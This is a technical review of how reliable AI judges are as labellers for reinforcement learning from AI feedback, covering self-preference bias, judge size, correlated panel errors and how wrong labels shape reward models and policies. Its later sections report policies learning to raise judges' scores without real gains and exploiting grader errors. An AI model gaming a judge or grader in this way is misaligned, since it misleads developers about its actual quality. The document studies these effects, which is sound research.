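The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average of seven rates, one for each rival model. The rates were 53% against GPT-4o, 50% against Mistral Small, and exactly 100% against each of the other five. Each 100% rate probably reflects only a few problems that Qwen had failed and a weaker model had solved.

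Strong models also had fewer chances to make this mistake. In a later replication, Llama 3.2 3B was wrong on 144 mathematics examples and Qwen2.5 72B on 20. Given how often each model favoured its own answer on those examples, Llama would make about 44 such errors and Qwen about 11. The stronger judge still produces fewer wrong labels, but its mistakes are concentrated on the problems it can't solve.

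Reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. The table gives the rates for mathematics. The last column shows related models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length.

| Judge | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Related model with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 23% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | 21% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60% | 27% | 24% |
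| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 56% | 35% |

The models in the last column judged their own answers and so failed on different problems, which means their results aren't exactly comparable with the other columns. Step-by-step reasoning helped less on factual questions, where it lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 8B only from 48% to 41%. This may be because reasoning helps a judge find an error in a calculation but can't give it a fact it never learned.

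### Self-preference or a shared mistake

A judge that made a mistake when answering a question may make the same mistake when judging answers to it. It would then favour that wrong answer even if another model had written it. Or the judge may be guessing, in which case it would favour its own wrong answer about half the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested these explanations with a control. They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and replaced it with an answer from a third model that was also worse than the rival's. Self-preference is then

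excess = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing the third model's worse answer.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33%, 5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so it was slightly more lenient towards other models' mistakes.

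Across 37,448 comparisons replicating four earlier studies, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in certain models and tasks. For example, the larger Qwen2.5 models still showed clear self-preference on factual questions.

The third model's wrong answer might be less convincing than the judge's own, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the third model made the same error as the judge. The results were consistent but more uncertain. For open-ended tasks, they relied on other AI models to decide which answer was worse, so the results for checkable questions are stronger.

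They also found that reasoning helped less than Chen, Wei and colleagues had found. With the control in place, step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference for some judges but increased it for several Qwen models.

When a judge picks a wrong answer, the label is equally wrong whoever wrote the answer, but the remedy depends on why the judge picked it. If most of these errors come from problems the judge can't solve, replacing it with an equally capable judge from another developer will prevent few of them. A correct reference answer, or a person who can solve the problem, would prevent more.

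### Measuring and reducing self-preference on open-ended tasks

Most preference labels concern answers that can't be checked against a known solution. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. On deliberately difficult cases, this rule matched three experts' view of which answers were equal 79.8% of the time.

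They then compared how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders with how often it picked a designated answer from another model in similar pairs:

bias = rate for its own answers − rate for other models' answers.

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured others' answers. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229.

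The subtraction doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The second rate counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions. When the judge is consistent on a pair, it picks exactly one of the two answers, so the rate is always half the judge's consistency, whatever style it prefers. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them heavily would still appear to favour itself. The scores show which judges favour their own kind of answer, but not that authorship is the reason.

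For preference labels, style may be the more useful target. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured self-preference as the share of wins a judge gave its own answers minus the share that two other AI models gave them. When they had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Rewriting is a risky fix for labels, however, because the human preference may have depended on the original wording.

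Yang and colleagues changed the judge's task instead. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these five criteria won overall. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the models that had been clearly biased. However, this method weights all five criteria equally, which people may not do.

How much self-preference matters for RLAIF depends on where the answers come from. Datasets such as MultiPref pair answers from different models, so a judge may favour its own answers or those of a related model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies, including one that adjusted for quality, in which judges preferred models from their own family. When a developer samples both answers from the policy, the judge can't favour one for its authorship, but a judge that prefers its own style can still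 favour whichever answer is closer to it.

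## Whether more capable judges close the gap

Many of the failures described so far shrink when the judge is a stronger model. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM 2 on their filtered summary samples. The smallest agreed with the human labels 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. The second increase in size helped less than the first, but it also had less room to help, since people might reach only about 80% on those samples.

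Recent judges also do well on some specialist work. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared AI judges with experts on whether legal research answers met rubric items. Kappa was 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.72 for GPT-5.4, and the latter implies raw agreement of about 87%. GPT-5.4's kappa fell by only 0.01 when four questions with nearly all the same labels were removed. This is a mild test of difficulty because it removes the easiest questions rather than isolating the hardest.

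Even a small, cheap model can now check facts against a list with few errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers from known points, so the right verdict on each point was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.7% of 1,800 verdicts wrong, but its errors were systematic. The model credited 10.4% of the points an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of the points an answer contained, and 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

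### Pairs with one right answer

In a harder test, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) measures whether judges can find a subtle mistake in an answer to a difficult question. GPT-4o answered exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems several times each. The benchmark keeps the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time, and pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which is correct. This also makes the 350 pairs similar to those in RLAIF when a developer samples both answers from the policy.

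Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to draft its own answer first. A judge that flipped a coin each time would pick the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing the first score as no better than random guessing. Guessing would score 50% only if the judge guessed once per pair and kept that guess in both orders.

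The table shows scores with the longer prompt, including those that the researchers added in 2025.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35% | 35% | 34% | 21% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 63% | 69% | 84% | 83% | 71% |
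| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 36% of the pairs and o3-mini on 19%, so about half of the failures disappeared within a year. GPT-4o is a less suitable starting point because the pairs come from questions that were difficult for it. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score dropped from 64% to 45%.

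The improvement was uneven. OpenAI's o3-mini made no errors on the 42 coding pairs but failed on a third of the knowledge pairs. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high added 20 points on reasoning but only 5 on knowledge, another sign that reasoning doesn't make up for missing facts. Models have become much better at mathematics and programming since early 2025, so judges probably make even fewer errors in those categories now.

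Judging ability also tracked problem-solving ability, as the solving model predicts. For three of the four models that Tan and colleagues tested on both tasks, the overall judging and solving scores differed by 2 points or less. The exception was coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly, although judging was harder because the model had to be right with each pair shown in both orders.

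*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three worse ones. Guessing would score 25%. Averaged over six categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Choosing among four answers is harder than comparing two. If a judge's errors were independent and it preferred the good answer to any single bad one 75% of the time, it would prefer the good answer to all three only 42% of the time. Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", but this matters little in practice because a short program can check such instructions.

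An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, trained on preference data, had the highest average in Malik and colleagues' results, at 84.1%. It scored 18 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recognising answers that stayed on topic, but 12 points lower in mathematics. Small reward models also matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench, but the scoring there favoured them because a reward model scores each answer separately. Its preference can't change with the order of the answers, and random guessing would earn it 50%, compared with 25% for a judge that must pick the correct answer in both orders.

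Larger judges aren't more accurate on every task that has a right answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) contains 3,808 tasks in which an AI agent has to call software tools in the right sequence. On the hard tasks, every judge levelled off at between 77% and 82% accuracy, whatever its size, when it had no correct solution to compare against. Information missing from the prompt or mistakes in the reference labels could produce a common limit. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, since giving judges the correct solution sometimes made them worse. A structured rubric helped by up to 6.5 points.

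### What changes with a new judge

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges. On LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't, the more accurate judges were less biased by answer order. They changed their verdicts less often when the answers were swapped, and the correlation between accuracy and these reversals was −0.957.

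The smallest Qwen model reversed 32.0% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, and the MiniMax models reversed between 11.7% and 14.7%. A measure of bias towards answers with meaningless padding fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. The correlation is limited evidence because it covers only eight judges from two developers on one dataset. The two measures also overlap, since a judge that reverses its verdict on a pair with one right answer must be wrong in one of the orders. The remaining reversals are therefore still a problem, as a judge that reverses 14.7% of its verdicts gives at least 7% wrong labels, averaged over both orders.

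Size helped much less on the other datasets that Yang, Hou and Yang used. The last column includes two models from other developers.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (which answer follows the instruction) | 46% | 68% | 90% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM (human preferences) | 78% | 77% | 86% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 63% | 69% | 74% (mimo-v2-pro) |
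| Judge's Verdict (answers to technical questions, rated on three levels) | 60% | 53% | 68% (GLM-5.1) |

A model nearly twenty times larger scored 21 points higher on LLMBar, 6 points higher on the users' votes and no higher on PandaLM. The best judge on PandaLM had a kappa of 0.75, while people reached 0.92 under the same procedure, so there was still room to improve. No judge came first on all four datasets. The differences between consecutive MiniMax releases were not statistically significant, so a newer version number is a poor reason to expect better labels.

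### Correct answers and people's preferences

General capability helps a judge directly when the label records which answer is correct, because a judge with more knowledge and better reasoning is more likely to find, for example, the error in a proof. If the label records what certain people prefer, the judge also needs information about those people that capability alone doesn't supply, such as that a particular group of readers likes short answers or that a group of teachers marks generously.

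*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that replacing three LLM judges with more expensive models from the same developers did not close the gap with human labels. The more expensive judges still rated lower than people on six of seven datasets. On essays by learners of English, the original judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each placed at most 4.2% in the top two of five levels, compared with 36.3% for the human labels. Those labels are the raters' average scores rounded to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. Rounding probably widens the gap, because nearly half of the averages lay exactly halfway between two levels. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out, such as how many mistakes to forgive in a learner.

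*LLMAdBench* compares capability with training more directly. Readers chose between two placements of an advertisement or called a tie. Qwen3 8B, a small judge, beat the majority vote of eight general-purpose judges after it was trained on human preferences. Before training, it was worse than all eight. It matched 40.3% of the human labels for advertisements marked as sponsored and 36.5% for unmarked ones, while the best single judges matched 48.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 50.3% (GPT-5.4). Training on human comparisons from about 200 conversations added 10 and 19 points respectively, which put it ahead of each of the eight.

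The results for unmarked advertisements show what the judge learned. Each figure is the share of human labels of a given kind that it predicted correctly.

| Human label | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 8B before training | Qwen3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version better | 55% | 12% | 50% |
| Second version better | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Tie | 3% | 22% | 53% |

The trained model's entire advantage over GPT-5.4 came from recognising ties. When readers had a clear preference, GPT-5.4 predicted it slightly better. On the question of which version readers preferred overall, GPT-5.4 was also slightly ahead for marked advertisements, by 55.1% to 53.6%. A developer who only needs a winner for each pair would therefore gain less from the trained model than the headline figures suggest. But tie labels are also useful because they show that readers don't care, and eight much more capable models had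 mostly failed to predict them.

Training on a group's labels can also help with taste in fiction, where general-purpose judges did little better than chance in Chen and colleagues' test. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which story in each pair was better. On 1,000 unseen pairs, the trained model picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The dataset differs too much from Chen and colleagues' for an exact comparison, and votes measure popularity as well as quality. Still, the result suggests that a model trained on enough of one community's choices can predict much of what looks like unpredictable taste.

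### Why panels of judges help less than expected

Instead of looking for one better judge, a developer can ask several and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 34.3% + 44.1% = 78.4%.

Five such judges would reach 83.7%, and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. But judges that make the same mistake outvote nobody. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that with probability ρ all the judges give the same verdict, as if they were one judge, and that otherwise they decide independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then ρ, and

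panel accuracy = ρ × accuracy of one judge + (1 − ρ) × accuracy of an independent panel.

| Correlation between errors | Three judges at 70% | Five judges at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.3 | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 0.7 | 72.5% | 74.1% |
| 0.95 | 70.4% | 70.7% |

At a correlation of 0.7, even an unlimited number of judges could not exceed 79%.

Real correlations are often that high. When Yang, Hou and Yang made panels by running one model several times on LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's. Predictions of the panels' accuracy were off by a median of 8 points when they assumed independent errors, and by less than 1 when they allowed for the correlation. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

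The smallest Qwen model scored 46.3% alone, 47.5% as a panel of three and 48.2% as a panel of five. Because this judge was wrong more often than right, voting would have lowered its score to 44.5% and then 43.1% if its errors had been independent. The scores stayed nearly constant instead, which shows that its votes were correlated. This result is not evidence of how much a panel of good judges would gain.

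Repeated runs of one model are especially likely to share errors, so a fairer test uses different kinds of judges. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted rating and writes no reasoning. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and checked how the language models had rated the same cases. The language models gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that independent errors would match 50.3% of the time, based on how often each judge gave that wrong rating to other cases with the same criterion and human label. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

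Many of these cases may be ones that people disagree on, rather than ones that are hard for AI judges. On the datasets with several raters per case, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The judges may all have sided with the same minority of people. The overlap between judges was smaller but still clear across all of Jev's errors, with the other judges repeating its rating 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected, depending on the dataset.

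The stronger, more expensive models repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors, and no panel of judges was reliably better than its best member. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work on more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If that holds for judges in general, panels will help less as their members improve.

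Some causes of correlated errors are easy to identify. If the prompt omits a shop's return policy, no judge on the panel has that information. Judges trained on similar text may reproduce the same misconception. They may also share biases. In *LLMAdBench*, six of the eight judges leaned towards the second version shown and only one towards the first, so a vote would not cancel out the effect of position.

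The eight-judge vote there did almost exactly as well as the best single judge and beat the average judge by less than 2 points. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best can therefore use a panel to avoid picking a weak one, but a panel of eight costs eight times as much to run as a single judge.

### When the more accurate judge trains a worse model

Label accuracy and policy quality don't always improve together, although developers usually want accurate labels in order to get a better policy. Raychev and colleagues used their 32-billion-parameter story judge to label pairs of stories, then trained smaller judges on those labels. At every size, smaller judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the large judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than those that gave a verdict at once.

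Each small judge then chose between pairs of new stories that a policy wrote during training. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the large judge than the policy trained with the judge that reasoned first. With 4-billion-parameter models, the peaks were 961 and 803 rating points, respectively. The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by the end, below the 542 of a policy trained with a model that had no special training as a judge.

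Larger judges that answered immediately still trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But a judge with higher accuracy on a fixed test was not necessarily better for training. The test used stories written by people, while the policy's stories kept changing as it learned to score higher with the judge.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results. The large judge that rated the policies answers without reasoning, so the small judges that also do so may share more of its errors than the reasoning judges do. A smaller follow-up with another AI judge was inconclusive, and people didn't compare the resulting stories.

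## What wrong AI labels do in training

Two judges that each get 10% of their labels wrong can train very different models, depending on how the errors are distributed. Random errors mostly slow the policy's learning. But if a judge keeps mislabeling the same kind of sample, the reward model learns those errors as if they were preferences, and more labels from that judge only reinforce them.

### Errors that fall at random

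Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and the judge reports the opposite of the human choice at a fixed rate e on every kind of sample. Its label favours A when a person would choose A and the judge gets it right, or when a person would choose B and the judge gets it wrong:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e.

If P is 0.8 and e is 0.2, a label favors A with probability 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two rewards equals the log-odds of this probability, so it shrinks from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The difference is still positive, so A still gets the higher reward.

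| Error rate (e) | Labels that favour A | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

Random errors at a rate below 50% don't change which answer most labels favour, but they increase the number of labels needed to identify it. It takes about four times as many when 68% of labels favour A as when 80% do. A developer who knows the error rate e can also reverse the formula to recover the original share: (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a correction for random flips into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model.

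Experiments on reward models mostly fit this account. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The reward margin fell more. It halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for a larger one, compared with 22% in the worked example. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss most of this damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline for a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, from 80.4% accuracy with a quarter of the labels random to 72.2% with three quarters random. With only random labels, it scored 53.2%, close to guessing.

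Wrong labels harm some training methods more than others. When *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, every method tested got worse, and standard DPO was highly sensitive to the flips.

A reward model trained on labels that carry no information about quality can still learn to reward a superficial feature, such as length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained with half the labels swapped tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and reward was 0.39, compared with 0.16 after training on the original labels.

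### Errors that follow a pattern

An error is systematic if it depends on something the reward model can detect, such as the subject of the prompt or the style of an answer. A gap in a judge's specialist knowledge and a bias towards long answers both cause systematic errors.

Two hypothetical judges are each wrong on 10% of samples. The first makes its errors at random. The second is wrong on 64% of tax questions, which make up a tenth of the data, and on 4% of the rest. If people prefer the better answer 80% of the time on both kinds of question, the reward margins are as follows.

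| | Ordinary samples | Tax questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with random errors | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Judge with concentrated errors | 1.24 | −0.34 |

The second judge's labels are better for 90% of the data. The rest are tax questions, where its labels train the reward model to prefer the worse answer because only 41.6% of them favour the better one. Voting can't fix this, since the majority of 101 such labels would be right only about 4% of the time.

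Correcting for the average error rate doesn't help. With e at 10%, the earlier formula turns 41.6% into 39.5%, which is slightly further from the truth. The correction requires the error rate for tax questions, which the developer can't learn from the judge's overall agreement with people.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the judge's preference probability and the human one. Random flips count as bias under this definition because they can turn an 80% preference into 68%. The difference matters more for the trained model when it moves the probability across 50%.

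A systematic error can also be harmless if it doesn't depend on the content of the answers. A uniform shift of the rating scale hardly affected the reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, probably because a shift that applies to every label doesn't teach the model to favour one kind of answer.

The same threshold appears when a grader marks single answers as right or wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise such a grader by

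J = share of correct answers it accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts.

If the grader errs at rate e on both correct and wrong answers, it accepts a share 1 − e of the correct answers and e of the wrong ones. J is the difference, 1 − 2e, which is the same factor that shrinks the preference probability. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of training, wrong answers become rarer when J is positive and more common when it is negative. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial grading errors, and its accuracy rose or fell as the mathematical model predicted.

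Their theory also implies that random errors affect only the speed of learning, not the final result, but real training stops before reaching that result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that runs with J at 0.3 in Rad and colleagues' experiments ended with scores of 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 for a perfect grader. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. In another study the survey covers, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still positive.

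*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that performance fell only slightly over a wide range of grader error rates. The best score during training on programming tasks was 0.892 when the grader accepted 5% of bad answers and rejected 5% of good ones. It was 0.869 with both rates at 30% and 0.851 with both at 40%. These are peak scores from single runs, so they probably understate the harm from noisier graders, whose results would depend more on stopping training at the right moment.

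Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do much more damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which one planted error of this kind cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

Graders used in practice can make both harmless and harmful errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that sometimes pass faulty code. On average, these errors did not widen the gap between training and held-out results beyond a margin fixed in advance. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks. These experiments concern checkable answers rather than preferences, but they also suggest that averages can hide harmful errors.

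### Better labels and better policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate AI labels train a better policy. They trained two summarisation policies, changing only the AI judge's prompt. Labels from the short prompt matched the human labels 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the detailed-prompt policy's summaries in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after correcting for length.

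This is a large effect for a difference of 1.9 points, and other results in the study make it doubtful that agreement alone caused it. The reward model trained on the less accurate labels predicted human preferences better, at 77.9% against 74.2%. Training on labels from a much less accurate judge, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, also did little harm. Its labels matched people's only 62.7% of the time, but the policy trained on them beat the baseline in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the largest judge's labels. Correcting for length lowers both figures to 59%.

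The small judge's errors may have been the less harmful kind. On 56% of samples, it favoured the same position even when the two responses were swapped. Averaging the labels from both orders moves them towards 50%, where they have little effect on the reward model. Lee and colleagues caution that comparing two policies isn't enough to determine how much label accuracy matters.

### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

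A model trained on AI labels can become more popular with raters while its answers get worse. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found this at Tencent, in *HRLAIF*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo label answers to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, and used the labels to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. People checked 500 answer pairs from each main type of prompt. The AI labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions.

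On multiple-choice questions, the judge's labels carried almost no information about which answer was correct. The judge tended to favor answers that were more detailed and better presented, so a reward model trained on these labels would probably learn to reward style more than correctness.

For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues replaced the basic labels with hybrid ones. The judge first checked each final answer against a known solution. If only one answer was correct, it won. If both were correct, the judge compared their reasoning. If both were wrong, the pair counted as a tie and had no effect on training. Label accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions, but the accuracy figures also exclude ties, so some of the rise may come from dropping difficult pairs.

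Annotators then assessed the policies on 240 Chinese prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They chose the better of two answers and separately judged whether each was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| Policy | Satisfactory answers | Preferred to the starting model's |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | – |
| Basic labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
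| Basic labels, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Hybrid labels, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

A developer who looked only at preferences would have chosen the basic labels over the hybrid ones. The two measures diverge because adding detail to an already good answer wins comparisons, but adding it to other answers introduces mistakes. For example, when a user asked for the next line of a classical poem, the starting model gave only that line, while the policy trained on basic labels added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

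With 240 prompts, the fall from 62.9% to 58.3% amounts to 11 answers, which is weak evidence by itself. But the average score on automatic tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4, after 360 steps of training on the basic labels. It stayed at 47.3 with the hybrid labels. The hybrid labels didn't increase the share of satisfactory mathematics answers, even though they were much more accurate than the basic labels in that subject. That share was 25% for the starting model and for both trained policies.

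### Human labels that the reward model doesn't learn

Replacing wrong AI labels with human ones may not be enough, because a reward model doesn't always learn the labels it trains on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant before and after training on 160,800 human-labelled pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The model gave the human-preferred answer a higher reward in 57% of pairs before training and 74% afterwards, but still favoured the answer people had rejected in the remaining 26%.

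Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo record whether each answer was helpful and harmless, and derived an AI preference from these records. The table shows how often that preference matched the human label.

| The reward model's ranking | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Matched people before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Matched people only after training | 26% | 74% |
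| Matched people only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched people | 18% | 34% |

The AI labeller and the reward model tended to disagree with the human labels on the same pairs of answers, despite being trained separately. Both models may misunderstand what people want in the same way, or many of the human labels on these pairs may be mistakes or arbitrary choices. Revel and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation, since the two answers were often hard to tell apart. GPT-4 Turbo rated 73% of all pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness, so its agreement rates must be based on the other 27%.

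The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell by 3 points when another language model reworded a small sample of the answers without changing their meaning. Changes in how positive an answer sounded were the only significant cause. The reward model has only 435 million parameters, and a larger one might learn finer distinctions. But a developer who pays for human labels on difficult samples should check afterwards that the reward model ranks those samples as people do.

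### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a policy to imitate example answers, known as demonstrations. In popular open datasets from 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, while the stronger GPT-4 often supplied the preference labels. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the labels' apparent benefit came from making up for weak demonstrations.

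To test this, they trained several open models in different ways on the same set of user prompts. In the RLAIF version, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then learned from AI preference labels on the other 90%, using DPO. This often raised its win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But a model that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and labelled the preferences, the labels added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

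The model that labelled the preferences was also used to judge the win rates. This should have favoured the policies trained on its labels, which makes their failure to achieve higher win rates more convincing. Because the judge was a model, the study can't show what people would have preferred.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. With preference labels on pairs of its own answers, the student can learn to choose the better ones, but it can't learn excellent answers that it never produces. It can learn those directly by imitating the teacher. The labels in this simulation come from the true quality scores, so the same limit would apply even if the judge made no errors.

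This result weakens the case for judging AI labels by how well policies trained on them perform. If a policy improves because a stronger model helped write its training answers, the improvement is little evidence that the labels were right.

AI labels may still be useful, including to the developer of the strongest model, who has no stronger model to imitate. Lee and colleagues found that a policy could improve even when the judge was the same model as the starting policy. The judge scored each reply directly during training, and people preferred the trained policy's helpful replies to the original's 66% of the time. Simonds and colleagues' later work on integrals and Motwani and colleagues' on stories also produced gains without a stronger judge. None of these experiments repeats Sharma and colleagues' comparison, but a stronger teacher can't explain their results.

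### Judges with and without reasoning

Near-perfect agreement on a fixed set of samples does not always predict how a judge will work in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this at Meta, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard" and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores, some with reasoning and some without. Each judge supplied the reward for training three policies, and the gold standard scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

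The table shows the judges' agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how the gold standard's scores changed for the policies trained with those judges.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold standard's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 0.86 | Kept rising |
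| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |

Training policies with the two judges with an agreement of 0.86 gave opposite results. A 4-billion-parameter judge succeeded by this measure, while a larger and slightly more accurate one failed. A larger judge without reasoning only delayed the decline.

However, the gold standard is itself a language model, and policies learned to score higher with judges, including the gold standard, without a matching gain in answer quality.

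Raychev and colleagues found the opposite with their story judges, but the large judge that rated their policies answered without reasoning. Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge reasoned at length. In both studies, the evaluator gave its highest scores to policies trained with the small judges that worked most like it. The results may therefore reflect similarity between judges more than the value of reasoning, and only human ratings of the policies' answers could separate the two.

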